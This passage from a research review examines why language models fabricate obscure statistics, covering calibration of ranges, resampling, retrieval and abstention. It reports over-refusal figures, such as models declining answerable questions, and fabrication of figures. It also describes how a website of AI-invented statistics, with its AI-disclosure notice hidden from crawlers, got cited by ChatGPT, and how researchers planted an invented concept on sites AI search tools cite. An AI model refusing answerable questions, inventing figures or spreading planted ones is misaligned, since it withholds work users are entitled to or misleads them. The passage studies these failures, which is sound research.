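However, Born and colleagues counted how often each concept came up in 100,000 discharge notes, not in the models' training data. Recall depends on how often the code appears next to the concept in the training data. This can't be measured from the notes, where doctors usually name conditions without giving codes. Several abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV and MCH, were among the terms that most often led to invented codes, even though hospitals use them every day. The study is therefore strong evidence against using a term's familiarity as a guide, but weak evidence against the first view.

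Another of its results fits that view slightly better. Models invented codes a little more often for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09. Born and colleagues suggest that codes for general concepts are more common in training data, but they did not check this.

GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a real code from a different catalogue, so some of the non-existent codes weren't fabricated either. The models did invent many of the others. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the rest of the number, and this digit was wrong in nearly all the codes with an invalid format.

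### Competition between facts

Counting how often a fact appears also leaves out competition from other facts. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that hallucination rises steadily with the logarithm of relative popularity, which is how much more common a competing piece of knowledge is than the one asked for. On this account, a county's rate could appear in 20 documents and the model could still answer with a state or national rate that appears in 20,000.

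Feng tested whether well-learned values crowd out others by checking whether a limit that the model gets right for one state turns up as a wrong answer for other states. Feng found no significant effect, but only 35 states had a limit that no other state shared, so the test could easily have missed a modest one.

Fame alone doesn't seem to lead models to the wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two scientists as candidate answers. Models made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Questions that involved a very famous scientist were generally easier, presumably because the models had enough information about that person to rule them in or out.

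A study by He and colleagues found that the same fact can be easier or harder for a model to recognise depending on its wording. One OLMo model accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Across four kinds of relationship, the models did better when the more common name came first. A document that records one version of this fact also records the other, so the number of documents can't explain the difference. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues more broadly that frequency helps to explain which facts a model stores, but not why the model sometimes answers wrongly when it has stored the necessary facts.

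### From ignorance to fabrication

Frequency predicts ignorance better than it predicts fabrication, because a model fabricates a figure only if it lacks the record and then answers anyway:

$$P(\text{fabricates}) = P(\text{no record}) \times P(\text{gives a figure} \mid \text{no record})$$

The experiments with deleted documents leave little doubt that frequency affects the first factor. The theorem about arbitrary facts also concerns this factor, but it gives only an average over many questions. The second factor depends heavily on training and answer format. In *KGHaluBench*, two models with equal knowledge hallucinated at very different rates because one abstained more.

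The second factor may even move in the opposite direction from the first. *HalluHard* (2026) compared invented artworks and papers with obscure real ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented ones. Its suggested explanation is that a real but obscure item leaves some traces in the training data and an invented one leaves none. That fits Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name can switch off the default refusal. (Jung and Gonen's finding that abstention on rare and invented things goes together doesn't contradict this. It means that models which abstain a lot on one tend to abstain a lot on the other, and the rates themselves can still differ.)

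If traces of a name encourage a model to answer, fabrication could be most common for places of middling obscurity. Here is how that might look, with made-up numbers:

| Place | No record of the figure | Gives a figure if it has no record | Fabricates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet that almost no document mentions | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Small county | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Large city | 10% | 90% | 9% |

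The model fabricates most often about the county, even though it has learned least about the hamlet. Studying only wrong answers in a forced format would not reveal this pattern, because the middle column would be close to 100% in every row.

No published study of official statistics appears to have measured both frequency and abstention, using exact counts from an open corpus and a model that was free to abstain. The best available estimate of frequency's effect is the 18% of variation that Smith and colleagues attribute to it. Their test used references rather than official statistics, and the models could hardly abstain. When models can abstain, frequency probably explains a smaller share of the variation, because it doesn't capture differences in how readily they do so.

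## Whether models know how uncertain their figures are

If a model with no record of Van Buren County's unemployment rate could estimate how far off its figure was likely to be, it could give a range, or decline to answer if the range was too wide to be useful.

When an answer is simply right or wrong, the best recent models judge their own uncertainty fairly well. A model that says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers should get about 80 of them right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, and found that it was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. (A human tester had a smaller gap than any of the models.)

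A single probability can't fully express uncertainty about a quantity. An economist who knows the area might give a rate of 3.9% only a one-in-ten chance of being exactly right, yet be nearly certain that the true rate is between 3% and 5%. To express this, a model has to give a range with a stated confidence, such as 90%. Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the ranges a model gives, and for 90% ranges it should be about 90%.

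A model can achieve high coverage with uselessly wide ranges, because a range from 0% to 100% contains every county's unemployment rate. A fair test must therefore also measure how wide the ranges are.

### Scoring a range

The Winkler score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, combines the two. For a range from $L$ to $U$,

$$\text{score} = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{miss}$$

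The miss is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the range contains the true value. The number $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the stated confidence allows. It is 0.1 for a 90% range, so each percentage point of miss adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better. Van Buren County's true rate was 3.6%, so three possible 90% ranges would score as follows:

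| Range | Width | Miss | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% to 4.6% | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3.8% to 4.0% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A model gets the best average score by reporting its uncertainty honestly. Lowering the bottom of its range by 0.1 points adds 0.1 to the width but reduces the penalty by 2 points whenever the true rate lies below the new range. The change improves the average score only if the true rate has more than a 5% chance of being that low. The same holds at the top, so the best 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

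Even a perfect range, like the word "approximately", signals doubt only about the value and not about whether a record exists.

### Ranges that are too narrow

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, which has 500 test questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is $10^{13}$. The models answered each question with a range, giving both ends as powers of ten. The main comparison covered GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all cheap models now far behind the best.

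Their 99% ranges contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time on average, and asking for more confidence barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% when the researchers asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. (The reference answers are rough estimates too, so a few of the misses may be the answer key's fault.)

GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities indicated much more uncertainty than the ranges it wrote. Epstein and colleagues had it answer with only a power of ten, given as a whole number, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They then built a set of answers, starting with the most probable and adding others until the total probability passed a target. With a 99% target, the sets contained the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the written ranges.

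Wider intervals explain part of that gain. At the 90% target, the token method raised coverage from 63% to 85% but worsened the Winkler score from 27.9 to 33.3. At the 99% target, it improved the score from 238 to 191. These results give the third view some support, since the model had computed a broader set of possibilities than it stated. However, the method is best suited to answers that fit into one token. An unemployment rate takes several tokens, and the probabilities for the first reveal only the first digit.

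### Seeing part of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation that they call the perception tunnel. On this hypothesis, a model has inferred a full probability distribution for the answer, but each time it replies it takes only one slice of that distribution into account and treats the slice as the whole. The slice always holds the same share $\beta$ of the total probability, and its position varies at random. If the full distribution is accurate, it follows that

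$$\text{coverage} = \beta\,(1 - \alpha)$$

If $\beta$ were 0.65, 90% ranges would cover about 59% of true values and 99% ranges about 64%. Coverage could not exceed 65% at any requested confidence level. These numbers are close to GPT-4o-mini's, but the researchers devised the hypothesis to explain flat coverage, so the match is weak evidence for it.

The hypothesis also implies a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times. The slices then fall in different places and together reveal the whole distribution. The lower end of a 90% range would be the value that 5% of the replies' lower ends fall below, and the upper end would be the value that 5% of their upper ends exceed. Epstein and colleagues prove that these values approach the correct ends as the number of replies grows, but they report no experiment with the remedy. It would fail if the full distribution was centred in the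 wrong place, as it may well be for a county that hardly appears in the model's training data.

### Real statistics and larger models

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 178 statistics calculated from real data on health, jobs and company finance. Most of the statistics combine randomly chosen conditions; for example, one is the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Few documents, if any, would contain the answers, so the models had to estimate. The researchers asked for estimates, so the answers weren't fabricated figures. Each model gave its estimates as probability distributions.

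The estimates were about as accurate as the average of five random cases from the data. The models were overconfident about company finance and health and underconfident about pay. On the health questions, a model's wider distributions tended to have larger errors, so their width could help a reader judge which figures to distrust. This link was unreliable for company finance and pay.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 similar questions. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did much better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. When the models reasoned for longer, they gave wider ranges, but these did not reliably contain the true value more often.

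On questions from an American health survey, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models default to low percentages when they are uncertain about health questions. A narrow range around such a default will usually exclude the true value.

The wording of the questions may account for some of this overconfidence. One of the sample questions asks for a percentage with a "95% confidence interval", a term that statisticians normally use for the sampling error of a survey. With 5,000 respondents, that error is less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. A model that interpreted the term this way would give a very narrow range, which would not indicate how confident it was in its own estimate.

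Models did considerably better on forecasts. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 figures that were still in the future when the models' training data ended, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. The models could search older news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true figure most often, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2's least often, at 61.5%. For values between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the true figure more than 80% of the time, but for values above 100,000, most did so less than 65% of the time.

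All the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off. In a separate comparison of three of them, ranges also widened when the researchers asked for a higher confidence level, although not by enough. The ranges therefore carry some usable information about how uncertain the estimates are, which was hardly true of the small models in FermiEval. But people expect forecasts to be uncertain, and a model may hedge less about a past figure that seems likely to have been published. Users also rarely specify a confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko left it out, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%.

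A model can give a wide range that still misses the true value. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted how well various algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true ones, yet GPT-5's contained the true value only 15.4% of the time, compared with 36.5% for ranges chosen at random.

### Correcting ranges with known answers

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, someone can widen them by an amount worked out from questions with known answers. Statisticians call this conformal prediction. To correct 90% ranges for county unemployment rates, one could proceed as follows:

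1. Ask the model for a 90% range for each of 99 counties whose rates are known.
2. For each county, measure how far the true rate lies outside the range. If it lies inside, count the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
3. Sort the 99 misses from smallest to largest and take the 90th.
4. Widen every new range by that amount at both ends.

If the 90th smallest miss is 0.8 percentage points, a range of 3.8% to 4.2% for Van Buren County widens to 3.0% to 5.0%, which contains the true rate of 3.6%.

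The choice of the 90th follows from the target:

$$k = \lceil 0.9 \times (99 + 1) \rceil = 90$$

The new county's miss brings the total to 100, and it is equally likely to hold any rank among them. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the widened range contains the true rate. This holds however poor the model's original ranges are. In FermiEval, the correction brought all three models close to the requested coverage and cut their average Winkler score for 99% ranges by 59%.

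The corrected ranges can be too wide to be much use. Hobor and colleagues used a version that scales with each original range, and their new ranges typically extended two to five times the original width on either side of the estimate. A range of 16% to 20% around an estimate of 18% would become 10% to 26% in the mildest of these cases, and in the most severe would run from below zero to 38%. (They describe this as making the ranges two to five times as wide, but by their formula it is four to ten times.)

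The guarantee also depends on the new question resembling the calibration questions, so that its miss is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Obscure statistics may well break this assumption, because calibration needs known answers, and the figures that are easiest to collect are often the ones models have seen most. If the 99 counties are all large, the 90th smallest miss might be only 0.2 points, and widening the ranges for small counties by that much would leave many true rates outside them.

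For unemployment, the solution is to calibrate on small counties, since they have official rates. A subject that hardly anyone has measured may have no suitable set of known answers. Even with a suitable set, the 90% coverage is an average over all questions. If half the counties are large and half small, coverage could be 98% for the large counties and 82% for the small.

The correction can't reveal that a figure doesn't exist, either. It would produce a range for October 2025 as readily as for November.

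### Reading uncertainty from hidden states

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states reflect how much its numerical answers would vary. They gave Llama 2 7B a series of numbers to continue and drew 100 samples of the next number. They then trained a probe to predict the spread of those samples from the hidden states at the end of the series, before the model had written any of its answer.

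The probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's own samples. The hidden states therefore indicate how widely the model's answers will vary, and a probe can estimate this spread without repeated sampling.

That doesn't show that the ranges contain the true figures. If a model almost always puts Van Buren County's rate between 4.1% and 4.5%, a perfect probe will give that range and miss the true rate of 3.6%. When Piskorz and colleagues compared single predictions with the actual next number in the series, the probe's errors were almost the same size as the model's.

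The probe was also less accurate on unfamiliar data. Its ranges were meant to contain 90% of the model's samples, but they contained 82% on real datasets that it had not seen in training, and 68% when the researchers trained it only on artificial series. In all these tests, the relevant numbers were in the prompt. A probe for fabricated figures would have to work on numbers from the model's memory, where the spread of the model's answers may be a worse guide to its errors.

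### Asking more than once

People without access to a model's hidden states can ask it the same question repeatedly and measure how much its answers vary. The reasoning in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) is that answers well supported by the training data should cluster more tightly than guesses. The paper uses this variation only as a first filter, because a model's errors are correlated across samples.

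Asking a question many times, like asking it twice, catches scattered guesses but can miss a number the model habitually gives. A model that writes one default value 90% of the time will repeat it five times in a row in 59% of attempts. The clusters that Buckmann and colleagues found in written county statistics suggest that such defaults may well exist.

If a model gives five answers between 3.7% and 4.0% to the same question, it may only have learned what rates are typical of the area. A small spread is therefore better evidence that the estimate is decent than that the figure comes from a record.

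Feng asked each of the 153 questions about Medicaid limits twice. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same figure both times for 93% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 77%. About 44% of GPT-5.6's repeated figures and 43% of Claude's were wrong, so agreement between answers was a poor reason to trust either model's figures. GPT-5.6's consistency means little, because Feng ran it at a setting that nearly always picks the most probable token. Claude's answers could vary more. Disagreement is still a good reason for doubt, because at least one of two different answers must be wrong.

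Besides outdated limits and limits from other states, the repeated errors included some that look like defaults. When asked about the limit for parents, each model twice gave a standard federal threshold (100%, 133% or 138% of the poverty line) for six states where that was wrong. A model with no record of a state's limit might well fall back on one of these familiar numbers, though Feng's data aren't enough to confirm this.

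In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer to trivia and science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a measure of disagreement between samples scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied and 0.46 at detecting errors that the model repeated every time (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If this also holds for statistics, resampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

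Reasoning before answering seems to make errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 8B model to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, some of which used multiple-choice tests. Reasoning made errors less common overall, but those that remained were harder to detect by asking again.

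Rewording the question between attempts should expose some errors that repeating it verbatim misses. But *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer whatever the prompt, and that measuring its uncertainty won't catch these errors.

Asking a second model is another option, but the evidence on it is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B consistently repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that confident errors often recurred across models from different companies, though it calls that comparison exploratory. Models may be especially likely to share errors about statistics, because two models that have learned the usual range of Tennessee's unemployment rates could easily give the same typical value for a county whose rate neither has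 learned.

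## Whether looking the figure up removes the problem

A model that can search for Van Buren County's unemployment rate doesn't need to have learned it. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, a system finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. If those documents contain the right figure, its rarity in the training data hardly matters. When the search misses the figure, the model still has no record of it but can now draw on several pages of related text.

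### From question to answer

Most systems follow four steps:

1. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, such as "Van Buren County Tennessee unemployment rate November 2025".
2. It searches a collection of documents, which could be the web, Wikipedia or a company's files.
3. It ranks the passages it finds and keeps the best few, often between five and twenty.
4. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer.

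Retrieving a passage that contains the right figure makes the model much more likely to write that figure, but doesn't guarantee it. If no retrieved passage contains the figure, the model can still write a number.

There are two common ways to rank passages. The older one, BM25, looks for words that the query and the passage share, and gives rare words more weight. The newer one uses a neural network to turn the query $q$ and each passage $p$ into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and multiplies the lists number by number:

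$$\text{score}(q, p) = E(q) \cdot E(p)$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers (real ones have hundreds or more). A query about Van Buren County, Tennessee, is (0.9, 0.4), a passage about that county is (0.8, 0.5), and a passage about Van Buren County, Michigan, is (0.9, 0.3). The Tennessee passage scores 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92 and the Michigan passage scores 0.81 + 0.12 = 0.93, so the system ranks the wrong county first.

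Embeddings also work worse for obscure subjects. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 14,000 questions compiled by Mallen and colleagues, checking whether the right answer appeared in the top ten retrieved passages. For well-known subjects, a leading embedding model succeeded 89.9% of the time and BM25 53.8%. For the most obscure, the embedding model fell to 55.0%, below BM25's 62.6%. An embedding model trained on extra questions about obscure subjects reached 74.5%.

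Retrieval is therefore also less reliable for rare facts, though better training reduces the problem. Retrieval success rates would also be harder to interpret for statistics, because a number like 3.6% appears in many unrelated passages.

### Where the figure gets lost

Source coverage is whether the documents a system can search contain the figure. No search can find the unemployment rate for October 2025, because nobody measured it. Other figures exist, but the search engine may not have indexed the page that contains them. It may also have indexed a page about county rates but not the database behind it, which shows a number only after a visitor chooses a state, a county and a month. A long table can also lose its meaning if the system splits it into passages that separate the numbers from their column headings.

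The search may also return a real figure for something else. A query about October 2025 will bring up articles about September and November, and a query about a small town may bring up the rate for its county. Sources can also define the same figure differently. For example, some include the five-point allowance in Medicaid income limits and others leave it out.

The chance of a right answer from the documents is roughly the product of three shares:

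$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{covered}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{covered}) \times P(\text{read correctly} \mid \text{found})$$

As a made-up example, if a collection contains 80% of the figures asked for, the search finds 75% of those, and the model reads 95% of the retrieved figures correctly, then the system answers 57% of questions correctly. Retrieval clearly helps in this case, but it leaves 43% of questions without a correct answer. Whether the model fabricates figures for those depends on how readily it abstains.

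### How much retrieval helps

When the right document is in the prompt, models make few mistakes. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 600 statements. Each model judged about 99% of them correctly when given the relevant news article, compared with between 65% and 85% from memory.

Retrieval helps less with official statistics, but the gains are still large. On the World Bank indicators in WorldBench, it cut one model's average error from 0.416 to 0.231.

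In September 2024 Google released DataGemma, a pair of open models connected to Data Commons, its collection of public statistics. The first model writes a query next to each number in its answer, and the system uses the query to fetch the official figure for comparison. In Google's tests, this raised the share of correct figures from between 5% and 17% to about 58%. With the second model, the system fetches the relevant tables first and passes them to a larger model, which writes the answer. Even in a collection built for the purpose, the second approach found no usable table for most of the test questions. In 2025 Google made the same collection available to other developers' models.

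More recent models can search the open web, and they find prominent figures reliably. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four models with web search estimate 16 major American indicators every hour in the weeks before their official release. Overall, the estimates were about as accurate as those of professional economists. When the models continued for five days after a release, their answers quickly converged on the published number.

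Those 16 indicators are among the most reported figures in the world, so the result is weak evidence about small counties. A user who asks for the October 2025 unemployment rate as a fact could get an equally sensible estimate and mistake it for the official rate.

### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

To study what models do in this situation, researchers need a way to tell when a text lacks the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. A passage that gives the rate for "Van Buren County" without naming the state is insufficient, because four states have a county of that name. A passage with a false rate for the right county and month is sufficient, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true.

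They tested five models on 115 difficult questions. People had labelled the text as sufficient for 63 of the questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Right, text insufficient | Abstained, text insufficient | Wrong, text insufficient | Wrong, text sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
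| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient text, but they still answered many of them wrongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never gave a wrong answer when the text was sufficient and did so more than a third of the time when it wasn't. (With only 52 questions, each answer is worth about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.)

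Models can answer correctly from insufficient text if they remember the fact or guess well, for example on a yes-or-no question. On larger standard tests, the leading models did so 35% to 62% of the time. They would probably do so less often for statistics, because a blind guess at an unemployment rate is much less likely to be right than a guess at a yes-or-no question.

Retrieval can also make models less likely to abstain. On one set of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6% when it was given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of that drop is an improvement, since the text often contained the answer. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may also make a model more confident. This would resemble Anthropic's account of familiar names, in that an article about the county's November rate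 may be familiar enough to trigger an answer about October.

A separate check on the retrieved text has had some success. A second model judged whether the text was sufficient to answer the question, and the system combined that judgment with the first model's confidence to decide whether to respond. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would be simpler. It would lose the answers that models get right from memory, but that seems a small loss for obscure statistics.

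Newer models abstain more often, but they also decline some questions they could answer. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), which accepts answers from either memory or retrieved text, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 87.7% of the questions it should have declined, but attempted only 78.7% of the questions that had an answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer, and a large Qwen3 model on 12.0%.

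Rates from different studies aren't strictly comparable, because researchers count abstentions differently. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), for example, can count an answer as an abstention if it includes a strong enough warning. A reply of "about 3.9%, but I found no published rate" might pass in one study and fail in another.

Earlier statements in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) inserted a confident statement from the assistant before giving models neutral evidence, which did not settle the question. With this statement in the conversation, a Gemma model abstained 31.9 percentage points less often, and gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, abstained 6.7 points less often. So a model that has already told a user the rate is 4.3% may be less likely to withdraw the number after an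 inconclusive search.

Many questions can also be answered only in part. If someone asks for the national unemployment rate in September and October 2025, the right reply gives the September rate and says that the October rate doesn't exist. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that earlier tests score a single answer per question, so they can't detect a reply that gets one half right and invents the other.

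### A number slipped into the question

Tests of abstention usually leave out a fact and check whether the model notices. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested what happens when the question supplies the missing fact but the source doesn't support it.

He added made-up premises to school mathematics problems. The text of one problem gave no prices and did not say that Jones was born in Ohio. When the question mentioned that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that it had no financial information. When the question instead mentioned that he sold each item for $3, the model could calculate with that price, so it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

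Four open models were tested on 150 problems in each version. When the premise was useless, 90.7% of replies from the largest, Gemma 4 26B, included a statement that it couldn't answer, compared with 78.7% when the premise supplied a number. The corresponding shares for the smallest Gemma model were 85.3% and 55.3%. Gemma 4 26B still gave an answer in 23.3% and 48.7% of cases, respectively, sometimes after expressing doubt, so its shares add up to more than 100%. The gap between versions was smaller in larger models, but it remained in all four.

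The same could easily happen with a statistic. Suppose a user asks how many people in a workforce of 2,000 were unemployed in October 2025, given an unemployment rate of 4.1%. A model may well answer 82. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody measured the unemployment rate for that month.

However, as Madiraju says, it is often reasonable to accept a premise from the person asking. The instructions in the main experiment didn't tell the models to rely only on the source, so the results don't show that the models failed at a check they had been asked to make. The evidence from reading passages is also weaker. When the question asserted a missing fact instead of asking for it, the smallest Gemma model noticed that the fact was missing 52.7% of the time, down from 94.7%, but two Qwen models noticed nearly every time in both versions.

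More worryingly, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented premise. Reading the question as hypothetical can't justify that. If a model attributes a user's guess at an unemployment rate to a source that doesn't contain it, the model has fabricated a record.

A model may also notice a gap and still not act on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models can recognise that a question lacks necessary information, yet keep reasoning and give a definite answer. When Madiraju told the smallest Gemma model to decide, before responding, whether to answer, ask for more information or reject the question, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%. He tried only one prompt on one model, so a better instruction might work.

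### Thin memory and thin sources

Retrieval may not fill the gaps in a model's memory, because places that few training documents mentioned may also be covered by few searchable documents today. The fact-checking study by Coelho and colleagues partly tests this, because its models judged the same statements from memory, with a Wikipedia search tool, and with the right article supplied.

The 600 statements came from news reports, 100 from each of six regions, and half were true and half false. The researchers grouped North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South. The models could reply "true", "false" or "unclear", and the researchers counted "unclear" as wrong.

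| Model | From memory, North / South | With Wikipedia search, North / South | With the right article, North / South |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% / 55.3% | 42.3% / 23.3% | 99.7% / 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% / 77.7% | 63.0% / 34.0% | 99.0% / 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% / 75.3% | 88.3% / 72.0% | 99.7% / 98.3% |

When given the right article, the models could read about Africa nearly as well as about Europe, and the gap between North and South almost disappeared. With Wikipedia, the gap stayed about the same for GPT-4o, grew slightly for Llama and rose from 14 to 29 percentage points for Claude. All three models did worst on African statements both from memory and with Wikipedia, as would be expected if Wikipedia and the models' memory both have little information about the same places.

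This evidence is only indirect, because the researchers didn't check whether Wikipedia contained the relevant facts. The models may have searched badly, and many ordinary news reports never appear in an encyclopedia, wherever they come from. The models were also asked to accept or reject news claims, rather than to supply a number.

Scores dropped with Wikipedia mostly because of more "unclear" answers. GPT-4o answered "unclear" 184 times from memory and 396 times with Wikipedia, while its false verdicts fell from 26 to 7. Claude's false verdicts fell from 42 to 24. Llama rarely answered "unclear" either way, and gave 100 false verdicts from memory and 95 with Wikipedia.

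In terms of fabrication, then, GPT-4o and Claude improved. An empty search seems to have led them to treat the answer as unknown, at least when the prompt offered "unclear" as a reply. Joren and colleagues instead found a drop in abstention, and the explicit third option may partly explain the difference. Llama had the same option but hardly used it, so the effect also depends on the model.

### Invented statistics on the web

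A search can also find a figure that someone made up. In March 2026 Metehan Yesilyurt launched StateGlobe, a website of invented statistics for 200 countries on topics such as online marketing. He published his main account of the site on the blog of his current employer, Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers.

An OpenAI model wrote all the pages. In his first account, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026), Yesilyurt describes combining 300 topics with 200 countries and asking for projections for 2026, with five key statistics on every page, which would come to about 300,000 figures. Seven months later, in *Publish stats, get cited* (2026), Yesilyurt, who had not checked any of the numbers, put the page count at 50,000 and the cost at about $30, and named a larger version of the model.

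Google's search engine soon almost entirely dropped the site, but ChatGPT continued to use it. According to Yesilyurt, ChatGPT requested pages from the site about 72,000 times in 30 days while answering users, and more than 10,000 visits had come from ChatGPT since March. More than 330 other websites linked to the site. In *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), Yesilyurt adds that the figures had appeared in an academic article, an Indian business publication and a research note from Qatar's largest financial group.

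ChatGPT can open a page without repeating a figure from it, and the account doesn't count the answers that did repeat one. The visits are better evidence, since people probably reached the site through links in ChatGPT's answers. Anyone can also send a request under the name of ChatGPT's software, so Search Engine Journal recommends checking such requests against OpenAI's published list of addresses. Yesilyurt built such a check for the site's own statistics in March, but he doesn't say whether the later total, which comes from his hosting company, was checked this way.

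Cornelißen (2026), in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, notes that outsiders can't verify the measurements, that the experiment covered only ChatGPT, and that its author has a commercial interest in the subject. The design also made the site harder to recognise as fake. Its home page carried a notice that AI had generated the content, but Yesilyurt deliberately hid it from automated visitors, so ChatGPT couldn't take the warning into account.

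A model that copies one of these numbers isn't fabricating by the definition used here, because it has a record, though a worthless one. The OpenAI model fabricated the number earlier, when it filled the pages. This is worse for the reader in one respect, because the invented figure now comes with a link.

Telling a model to abstain when the evidence is poor may not help much. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) took passages that contained the right answer, replaced that answer with a plausible wrong one, and mixed each altered passage with four that contained no answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* summarises this line of research as showing that instructions to abstain work well on small models when the evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. A model could reject a false population for France because it learned the real one in training. It has nothing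 to compare with an invented figure for marketing budgets in a small country, so it would have to judge whether the website is reliable.

False information about obscure topics may be easier to plant for a similar reason. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes researchers who invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, while posts on other topics were mostly not picked up. Posts about an invented concept have no genuine pages to compete with, and neither do posts about a statistic that nobody has collected.

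Bad figures also reach AI answers without anyone planting them. In *Zombie Stats*, Grenfell (2026) asked five AI assistants 200 questions that call for a number and traced 1,285 of the statistics they cited through the links. Fewer than half led to a study that gave the same figure. All five assistants repeated the claim that 44% of salespeople give up after one follow-up attempt, but Grenfell found no study behind it. His company, Trakkr, sells AI-search tools. Questions about business probably attract more recycled figures than questions about unemployment rates, which have an official source.

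## Whether models can be taught to say that a statistic is unavailable

A model that has no record of a statistic, either in memory or from a search, can honestly say that it doesn't know the figure, that no such figure exists, or that it can offer only an estimate. These replies require different knowledge, so training a model to give one doesn't necessarily teach it the others.

### Three honest replies

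The reply "I don't know Van Buren County's unemployment rate for November 2025" is a statement about the model. To give this reply at the right times, the model needs some indication of whether it has retained the rate, but no information about the county. The reply is honest even though anyone can look up the rate.

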